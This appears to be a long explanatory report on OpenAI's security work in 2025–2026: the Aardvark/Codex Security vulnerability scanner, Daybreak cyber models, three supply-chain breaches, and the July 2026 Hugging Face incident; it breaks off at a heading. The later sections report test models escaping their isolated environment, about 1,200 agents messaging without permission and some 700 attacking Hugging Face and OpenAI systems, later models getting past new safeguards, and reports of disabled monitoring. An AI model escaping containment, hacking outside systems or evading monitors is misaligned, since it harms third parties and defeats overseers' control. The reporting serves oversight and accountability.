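Aardvark starts by reading a project's whole repository, which holds the code and its change history. It then writes a threat model, a description of what the software must protect and where an attacker might get in. For an online shop, it might record that anyone can use the search box but only staff should be able to issue refunds. Users can edit the threat model in the current version, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. Editing is useful because the code alone may not show how a company runs it. For example, a refund page that looks exposed might be on a network that only employees can reach.

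Programmers change a repository in small batches called commits. Aardvark checks each new commit against the threat model and the rest of the code, because a change can look harmless and still break a protection somewhere else. Suppose a programmer at the shop adds a second way to issue refunds, for a mobile app, and forgets to check that the user is on staff. The new lines look fine by themselves, and only someone who knew the refund rule would notice the missing check. When a customer first connects a repository, Aardvark also scans its history for existing flaws.

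When Aardvark suspects a flaw, it tries to exploit the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack should do no harm. At the shop, it could log in as an ordinary customer and ask for a refund. If the refund goes through, the flaw is almost certainly real. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, then writes a patch, which Aardvark scans for problems. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to apply it. This is a sensible precaution because a patch can fix the flaw but break a feature that customers need.

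### How it differs from older tools

Fuzzing, a much older technique, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. It is very good at finding memory errors, and it requires no information about what the program is for. But most fuzzers would miss the refund flaw, because the program doesn't crash when the wrong person gets a refund.

Software composition analysis checks a program's third-party components against a list of known vulnerabilities. If the program uses version 2.1 of a library and someone has reported a flaw in that version, the tool raises an alert. This is quick, but it can't find unreported flaws, so it would have missed the back door in XZ Utils until the engineer who found it disclosed it publicly.

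OpenAI said Aardvark relied on neither method and looked for bugs as a human researcher would, by reading code, writing tests and using tools. The examples in OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, include two flaws that would not normally cause a crash. One was a way around two-factor authentication in Gogs, a program for hosting code. The other was in software that failed to renew a user's login session after a password change, so a thief who was already logged in might stay logged in. The examples also include memory errors in GnuTLS, an encryption library, of a kind that fuzzers often find.

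The approach is slow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Codex Security to help developers fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the first study of a repository could take days. The approach also doesn't make older methods such as fuzzing obsolete. When OpenAI worked with outside security researchers on open-source projects in 2026, they built new fuzzing tools.

### The figures from October 2025

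OpenAI tested Aardvark on "golden" repositories containing vulnerabilities that the company already knew about or had planted, and Aardvark found 92% of them. OpenAI did not say how many repositories or vulnerabilities the test included. GPT-5's training data may also have included information about some of the known flaws, and planted flaws can be easier to spot than accidental ones. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI went too far in saying that it demonstrated "real-world effectiveness".

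Aardvark had also found numerous vulnerabilities in open-source software, ten of which had received CVE identifiers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each recorded flaw its own number. An identifier is decent evidence that a flaw was real, though not that it was serious. Ten is also very few compared with the more than 40,000 CVEs reported in 2024, by OpenAI's count.

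Aardvark's best-known find was in OpenSSH, a program that administrators worldwide use to log in to remote servers. According to the summary of a16z's podcast episode with Knight, Aardvark found a memory corruption bug, an error that can make a program overwrite or misuse its own memory. Such bugs can let an attacker take over a machine, though some only cause a crash. The episode's title refers to the find. In the interview, Knight described how models had begun to discover bugs that people had missed for decades.

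OpenAI later named OpenSSH among the projects to which it had reported critical vulnerabilities, but none of the numbered examples it published in March was from OpenSSH. The find is good evidence that Aardvark could spot a bug that many expert readers had missed, but how dangerous the bug was is less clear.

OpenAI's last figure, from its own testing, was that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. That is a reason to check every commit, since a busy company may make thousands a week. The figure can also be used to estimate what 92% would mean in practice.

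### Why 92% is not enough to judge the tool

The 92% figure measures recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds. A tool could get perfect recall by flagging every commit, so a security team also needs to know how many of the alerts are real. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate in October.

The following numbers are therefore only an illustration. If OpenAI's 1.2% figure is right, 120 of every 10,000 commits introduce a bug. At 92% recall, the tool catches about 110 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,880 clean commits, it raises about 99 false alarms, and roughly half of its alerts are real. If it flags 5% of the clean commits, fewer than one alert in five is real.

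| Clean commits that raise a false alarm | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 99 | 53% |
| 2.5% | 110 | 247 | 31% |
| 5% | 110 | 494 | 18% |

Recall is 92% in every row, but the tool in the first row would be very helpful, while the one in the last row might be a nuisance. Clean commits outnumber bad ones by about 80 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alerts.

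The ratio of false alerts to real ones may be worse than the table suggests, because the 1.2% covers all bugs, and many bugs have nothing to do with security. If only 12 of the 10,000 commits introduced a vulnerability, the tool would catch 11 of them, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100 false alerts.

The validation step is meant to solve this problem. A flaw that Aardvark has triggered in the sandbox is much less likely to be a mistake than one it has only inferred from reading the code. Suppose, again as an illustration, that validation removes nine in ten of the false alerts in the last row and wrongly discards five of the 110 real ones. The team would then see 105 real alerts and 49 false ones, raising the share of real alerts from 18% to 68%.

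Validation can't settle every case, because some real flaws appear only with particular hardware, unusual timing or a setting the sandbox lacks. Failing to trigger a suspected flaw therefore doesn't prove the code is safe. OpenAI wrote in March that the agent tests suspected flaws "where possible", and that it does better when the customer provides an environment tailored to the project. Even a confirmed flaw may be unimportant if no attacker could reach it in the system the customer actually runs.

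### Codex Security after Knight left

OpenAI changed Aardvark's name to Codex Security on 6 March 2026, less than six weeks after Knight's farewell note. It built the agent into Codex and opened it to several groups of paying customers, with the first month free.

OpenAI also said that the agent had found a critical authentication flaw in the company's own code early on. The flaw crossed the boundary between customers and could presumably have let one reach another's data. OpenAI's security team patched this and many other issues within hours. The flaw is the clearest public example of Knight's second job helping with his first, though OpenAI didn't say when the agent found it or which product it affected.

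OpenAI finally addressed false alarms in its March announcement, saying that the false positive rate had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the beta, and that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not give the starting figures. In the illustration above, halving the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% still leaves more than two false alerts for every real one.

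Over 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in testers' repositories and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. That is about one critical finding in every 1,500 commits. This low rate doesn't show how many of the critical findings were correct, although OpenAI treated it as a sign that the tool kept noise down.

The number of CVEs had risen only from 10 to 14, two of which someone else had also reported. The announcement's appendix lists 16, perhaps because of those two. Seven of the 16 seem to come from one project, Thorium, so the CVE count is a poor guide to how much software became safer.

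OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported on 22 June that the product had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases since March, a monthly rate around seven times that of the beta. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

The smaller number is the better evidence because somebody looked at those 70,000 findings and recorded a fix, which most people wouldn't bother to do for a false alarm. But OpenAI didn't explain how the system decides that a finding is fixed. A finding could disappear because a programmer repaired the flaw, because someone deleted the code for another reason, or because a later scan missed it. OpenAI also didn't say how many findings users had dismissed as wrong, so the table above still can't be filled in with real numbers.

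### The burden on volunteers

By June, OpenAI thought the main difficulty had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. This is a serious problem for open-source software, which often depends on a few people. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Maintainers had told OpenAI they already received too many poor reports. An AI tool with a high false-alarm rate could therefore make their software less safe by taking up time they need for real flaws.

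OpenAI had anticipated some of this when it launched Aardvark. Security researchers often give developers a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it, but OpenAI adopted a policy without rigid deadlines. This helps volunteers who may face dozens of reports at once. It also gives slow developers less reason to hurry, while users keep running software that an attacker with a similar AI tool could break. The policy makes more sense for volunteers than for large companies that can afford to fix their products.

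In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, human experts check each of the AI's findings, remove duplicates and test the patches before a maintainer sees them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including the programming language Python and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The scheme resembles what Knight had hoped to do for volunteers, though he had left OpenAI months earlier and there is no evidence that he planned it.

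OpenAI later reported on *Daybreak*, its cybersecurity product page, that the work had covered 65 projects and produced 1,885 issues and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That is 69% of the patches, and equal to about a quarter of the issues. These are OpenAI's own counts, and many issues may still have been waiting for review. But maintainers have little reason to accept a worthless patch, so the 458 are probably the best public sign that this work helps. Human reviewers deserve part of the credit, and ordinary customers of Codex Security don't get their help.

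### Rival tools

Anthropic had introduced a similar tool, Claude Code Security, two weeks before OpenAI renamed Aardvark. OpenAI would also compete with traditional security vendors, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). Start-ups such as Herbert-Voss's RunSybil were selling AI security products too. OpenAI claimed that Codex Security found complex vulnerabilities "that other agentic tools miss", but its announcement did not compare it with any of these competitors.

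Some of the vendors became partners in June, when OpenAI started a programme that let security companies build its models into their own products. The first members included Tenable, which had exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT the year before, and Proofpoint.

In July OpenAI published the code of a command-line version of Codex Security, which programmers run by typing instructions. Constantin reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (2026) that the published code was only the outer layer, and that OpenAI still limited the scanner itself to approved customers. Constantin saw the release as a way to compete with Anthropic's product, by then called Claude Security, and to reach the five million people who used Codex each week.

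This kind of restriction is well justified, because a tool that finds flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. It also helps OpenAI commercially, since users of the free code still need OpenAI's permission to do much with it.

### Cybersecurity in OpenAI's business by November 2026

Codex Security became part of Daybreak, a larger programme that OpenAI launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many security questions because the answers could help criminals, but this also hinders people testing their own systems. Daybreak gives approved users models that refuse less.

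OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work such as reviewing code. Daybreak Red, for researchers with permission to test a system, adds specialised models that can also develop attacks. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and monitors their use, and from September it required individual users to have hardware security keys.

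In one of OpenAI's own tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it was based on. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. The specialised model's main advantage was that it complied with far more requests for advanced work.

OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced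 less than a fifth as many working attacks on Linux.

These results are much stronger than Aardvark's ten CVEs a year earlier. A working attack is also the best way to rule out a false alarm, because it proves that the flaw exists. But expert researchers ran the model, so a typical Codex Security customer shouldn't expect the same results.

The sales effort also grew. In August OpenAI made Dali Rajic its chief revenue officer. Forlini's *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (2026) reported that he had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google owns. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that he replaced Denise Dresser, who wrote that she had made "the difficult decision to leave". The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* later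 reported instead that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoned to tell her that her time there was ending.

Rajic took over the push to sell security products to companies, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (2026). Aiello and Gibler were already leading the products. At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI launched Codex Security Cloud, which scans repositories continuously and prepares tested fixes, as 赛博禅心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*. Knight's team had shown something similar to a few partners 11 months earlier.

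OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the aim as protecting essential services, and the recipients include local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Much of the offer is credits for OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs the company much less than $1 billion. Some recipients may become paying customers when the six months of support end.

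Google and Anthropic were pursuing the same customers. Both gave vetted defenders access to powerful models with fewer restrictions, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and Google through Fairwind. Shao cited a Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's share of that market is unclear.

By late November OpenAI apparently hoped that security would become a bigger business than coding, one of its most important markets. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry* suggests that the company had not yet worked out how. The product was in private testing when Knight left, and within ten months it was part of one of OpenAI's main commercial bets. Most of that growth happened under other people and with newer models, so it is better evidence of the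 promise of his idea than of his record as a product manager.

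## Three security incidents that came through outside software

Between November 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI disclosed three attacks that came through outside software. In the first, a hacker stole user data from Mixpanel, a supplier. In the other two, attackers put malicious code into Axios and TanStack, free software that programmers build into their own, and OpenAI's computers downloaded it. OpenAI found no sign that any of the attackers had obtained users' conversations or its research. Its security department's response was mostly routine work, such as establishing what the attackers had reached, replacing keys and getting users to update their apps.

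### Mixpanel

Mixpanel records how people use a website so that the site's owner can improve it. OpenAI used it on the site where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel detected a "smishing" campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November 2025, according to its post *Our response to a recent security incident*. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about some of OpenAI's users. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reported that the attack also affected other Mixpanel customers.

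Mixpanel did not explain how the text messages led to the theft. *The Breachies 2025* (2025), a list of the year's worst data breaches, gave Mixpanel the "Say Something Without Saying Anything Award". Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The stolen data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites that referred them, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include chats, passwords, payment details or API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use OpenAI's models.

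This was a fairly small loss, but a criminal could still use the data. A fake OpenAI email is more convincing if it greets a programmer by name and quotes the right organisation ID, and the programmer may have keys worth stealing. OpenAI warned users about such emails and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

OpenAI first described the people affected as API users, who connect their own software to its models. On 19 December it added that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help centre tickets or logged in to its site for programmers. It said it had notified these users at the same time as everyone else and was only correcting the description. If so, the error did these users little harm, but it misled the public for more than three weeks. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach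 via Mixpanel hack*, for example, had reported that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users.

Mixpanel gave OpenAI the dataset on 25 November, 17 days after detecting the campaign, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the theft the next day. Mixpanel had told OpenAI earlier that it was investigating, but OpenAI did not say when.

OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for them. These are sensible steps, but sending suppliers less data would also help. A company can usually study how people move around its website without giving an analytics firm their names and email addresses. OpenAI did not say whether it would share less in future.

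### Axios

Axios is a free library that JavaScript programs use to send and fetch data over the web. It is unrelated to the news outlet Axios. Programmers download the library more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. On 31 March 2026, hackers who had taken over a lead maintainer's account published two infected versions. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, as Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) reported. Microsoft reached the same conclusion, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*.

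OpenAI prepares its Mac apps with an automated series of steps, called a workflow, on the code-hosting service GitHub. That day the workflow downloaded one of the infected versions and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow also had access to the certificate the company used to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas.

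A code-signing certificate proves that a program comes from a particular developer and that nobody has changed it since the developer signed it. Macs use these certificates to decide whether to trust an app, as AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* explains. A thief with OpenAI's signing material could have signed a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI's and used it to steal whatever people typed.

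OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, which was the right decision because a stolen one could have been used to make a convincing fake of one of the world's most popular apps. OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its published software.

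Replacing the certificate meant that Mac users had to update their apps by 8 May, when OpenAI would revoke the old one. OpenAI delayed this because revoking it immediately would have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarising new software with the old certificate. Notarisation is a separate check in which Apple scans an app for malware. Without it, a Mac would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning, so the delay carried only a small risk.

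Some users evidently missed the notices. After the deadline, their Macs flagged old copies of OpenAI's apps as malware and moved them to the trash. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that its editors saw this happen with Atlas. The only problem with the apps was the revoked certificate, and AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* advised readers to download them again. On a help page, OpenAI told companies that allow only approved software on their Macs to update any rule that relied on the old certificate's fingerprint, a code that identifies the certificate.

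OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow identified an outside component by a "floating tag", a label the component's owner can move to new code, instead of naming one exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks newly published software until others have had time to notice problems. Both precautions were well known before 2026. OpenAI had said in 2024 that changes to the code running its research infrastructure needed several people's approval, but on this separate system a stranger's code ran without anyone at OpenAI reviewing it.

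### TanStack

The third attack began with a weakness in how TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications, published its software. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes the steps. On 10 May an outsider proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code. TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with more permissions than an outsider's code should have. The code used those permissions to plant malicious files in a cache, a store of files that different workflows reuse to save time.

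The next day TanStack's maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, and the workflow that publishes new versions loaded the planted files. The malware then used that workflow's permissions to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages in six minutes, so the attacker didn't need to steal a maintainer's password. TanStack's own monitoring missed the attack, but outsiders noticed it within about 20 minutes. Luck helped, as it had with the XZ Utils back door. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

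Installing an infected version ran the malware, which searched the computer for passwords and keys and tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. The malware was part of a campaign that hit more than 170 packages that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

Two OpenAI employees' devices were among the infected computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reported unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The company said the attackers had taken "only limited credential material", meaning things like passwords and keys, and no other information or code. It cut off the affected devices and accounts, replaced every credential in those repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and again brought in a forensics firm.

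The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows apps, and OpenAI listed its Android signing keys as "impacted". It did not say clearly whether the attackers had copied any of them, although SecurityWeek called the certificates stolen. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer a request for more details. OpenAI replaced all the certificates, but only Mac users had to update their apps, by 12 June, when OpenAI would revoke the old Mac certificate. On that day, Onizuka's *ChatGPT sur Mac* (2026) was still telling French readers to update before the app stopped working.

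This was the second such deadline in five weeks. The certificate that OpenAI retired in June appears to have been the one it introduced after the Axios incident. In April OpenAI listed version 1.2026.051 of ChatGPT for Mac as the earliest with the new certificate, and in May it listed version 1.2026.118 as the last with the "outdated" one, so the replacement lasted only about two months. OpenAI had kept it in a repository that malware on an employee's device could reach, which is hard to excuse so soon after the first incident. It would be safer to keep signing keys in a dedicated device or service that signs software on request without releasing the key.

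### Why the new controls did not stop the malware

After Axios, OpenAI had sped up work to better protect credentials in the systems that build its software, introduce minimum release ages and add software to check where new packages came from. But OpenAI acknowledged that it was rolling these protections out in phases and had not yet updated the two employees' devices. It said the new settings would have prevented the download. This is credible, because outsiders spotted the infected packages so quickly that a minimum release age of one day would have been enough.

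Companies have good reasons to introduce such settings gradually, since a mistake can stop all their programmers from working and a minimum release age can delay urgent security fixes as well as malware. But OpenAI had identified the missing setting in its build workflow by 10 April, a month before the TanStack attack. Employees who could open repositories containing signing certificates should have been among the first to get it. OpenAI didn't say how many devices it had already updated, so the two may have been typical or among the last to be updated.

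OpenAI was luckier than Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software that the same campaign hit on the same day. Grafana Labs wrote in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that it had replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed but missed one. On 14 May an attacker began using that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

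OpenAI reported no misuse of its own stolen credentials on 13 May, but that was too early to be sure, since Grafana Labs' attacker first acted a day later. Replacing every credential in the affected repositories gave OpenAI a good chance of avoiding the same outcome, though Grafana Labs had also thought it had replaced all of its affected credentials.

### Before and after Knight's departure

OpenAI handled the two incidents after Knight's departure in much the same way as the one before it. Each time, it published an account of the incident, made a change in response and told users what to do. In May it also admitted that its fix was unfinished. The security department evidently kept functioning after Knight left in January 2026.

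This is weak evidence about the effect of Knight's departure, because by the time of the Mixpanel theft he had already moved to products and Stuckey was CISO.

| Incident | Attack, or first detection | OpenAI's report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | 8 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 18 |
| Axios | 31 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 10 |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 2 |

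These dates don't necessarily show that OpenAI was getting faster, because Mixpanel caused much of the delay in its own case. OpenAI also didn't say when it discovered that it had run the infected version of Axios, so the ten days could reflect slow detection, a careful investigation or both.

Three incidents, one before the departure and two after it, are too few to show that security got worse. If incidents were equally likely in periods of the same length before and after the departure, at least two of the three would still fall in the later period half the time, just as three coin tosses give at least two heads half the time.

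The number of incidents also depends on what attackers are doing. The Axios and TanStack attacks hit widely used software and happened to reach OpenAI along with many other companies. InfoQ described such attacks as increasing across the industry. OpenAI has also had security problems beyond these three incidents. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, September 2026) reported that researchers had reached the company's internal systems by combining a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system.

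## The incidents inside OpenAI in 2026 and the staff warnings before them

In July 2026, almost six months after Knight left, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked another company. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After each incident, a news organisation reported that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders about security, in some cases while Knight was in charge of it.

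### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It gave them exercises in a closed environment and relaxed some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet to look for answers, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

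About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own exercise, exchanged messages without permission, and some 700 of them joined the attack, although nobody had told the models to attack anyone. The models obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The models were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the wording was rather flattering to OpenAI, which had taken about a week to notice that its models were attacking another company.

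OpenAI had also had earlier chances to stop the tests. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes several signals.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model exchanging messages and models reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July alert apparently did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
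| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened access, then resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI connected this with its own tests on 20 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

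The advice of 27 June is understandable. A hacking test produces alerts that resemble hacking, so staff who trace an alert to a test may reasonably think they have explained it. But the responders had also found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, which they were not supposed to do. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the next alert apparently didn't know this. By then two groups inside OpenAI had seen the problem, but neither group's observations had reached the people who most needed them.

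OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Outside review and questions from Congress

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done on its network and elsewhere. It also asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. OpenAI was much more open than it had been after the 2023 hack, which it hid from the public for over a year.

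Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Altman dated 2 September that the independent investigators had received only six days of supervised access and had not seen everything the models wrote. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first unauthorised messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators said they couldn't rule out errors in their analysis, which relied partly on AI.

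Their task was to explain how the models behaved, not why OpenAI's staff and managers reacted as they did. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its own procedures for responding to such incidents. That review would be more useful for judging the security department.

In a letter dated 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested a briefing. They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

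Casar wrote separately on 10 August to ask for the models' logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to documents it had already published, and Casar called the reply "insufficient". He wanted to know how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement about the incident. He also asked about reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. OpenAI had not confirmed or denied those reports in any document.

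Casar wrote that evaluations continued after the alert on 5 July, which was slightly unfair because OpenAI interrupted them for about two days. But his question about monitoring was good, and it became more pointed when the Times reported later that month that employees had complained about the monitoring.

Another open question was whether the models had reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's risk policy. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading they had. OpenAI did not answer the magazine directly but referred to its review. In September Casar was still asking how OpenAI had classified the models and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test began.

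### Repairs that did not hold

OpenAI first shut down the experimental model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research, and briefed the Safety and Security Committee on the effects. In August it set out a longer plan to isolate tests better, monitor the models' reasoning, train them to behave better and make incident response more centralized.

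The last of these measures addresses the mistakes of May and June most directly, because somebody who receives every report about a test can see that an odd message and a network alert are related. Better isolation is also necessary, but OpenAI had thought the old environment was highly isolated.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that had gone unnoticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models, then announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns. Cancelling a release is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had begun to take internal objections seriously, at least under intense public scrutiny.

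Employees may not have felt free to speak, however. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted a wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that they had known about it for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that does not fully address the accusation against executives.

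In October, WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three former employees believed OpenAI had fired them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It had similarly accused Aschenbrenner of leaking in 2024.

### The e-mails reported by The New York Times

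Two employees had warned top executives months before the July attack. In e-mails that The New York Times saw, they worried that OpenAI's newest models "were not being appropriately monitored during testing". Executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, OpenAI added no further safeguards.

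OpenAI's findings suggest that the staff were right to worry. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses on models available to customers would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had left them off to measure the models' full abilities, but it could have monitored the models without stopping them from attempting the exercises. The e-mails may have concerned other tests, though, so acting on them might not have prevented the attack.

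Employees had raised other concerns over several months. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times article, reports that they asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had vulnerabilities. The two employees said the company ignored such questions or acted too slowly.

Outside researchers had similar complaints. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. Hacktron said the flaw could have given it access to employees' Slack conversations. OpenAI at first objected to the researchers' methods, and Stuckey wrote a disparaging message about how far they had gone. The two Chinese accounts translate his key word differently, 凤凰网 with a word closer to "pathetic" and 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, with one closer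 to "regrettable". Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

One of the Hacktron researchers criticised OpenAI for relying on other companies' software, such as Slack, for work this important. This complaint is weaker than the one about OpenAI's first response, because many large companies use Slack and a messaging system that OpenAI built itself might well have more flaws.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security group, reported a flaw that let an attacker who had already broken into a user's device read their private ChatGPT conversations. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report sat in OpenAI's official system until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

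OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted immediately on flaws that outsiders found. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account. Pusateri also said the company had slowed some AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

The Times did not give an exact date for the e-mails. If they were from the spring of 2026, Knight had already left, but if they were from before 26 January, he was still at OpenAI, working on Aardvark. Either way, he was no longer in charge of the company's defences. 凤凰网's account of the article does not mention him.

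The Times called Knight's successor, Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Employees told the paper that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the everyday decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Fortune had given Stuckey the same title in December 2025, and the later reference indicates that he still had the job eight months after Knight left.

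Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had left testing environments and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, called OpenAI's security very bad but said its rivals' was not much better. OpenAI had the most known cases, with about a dozen in which its systems broke into organisations or tried to. But a company that investigates more thoroughly may find more cases, so the count is an imperfect measure of whose security was worst.

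### The recording device

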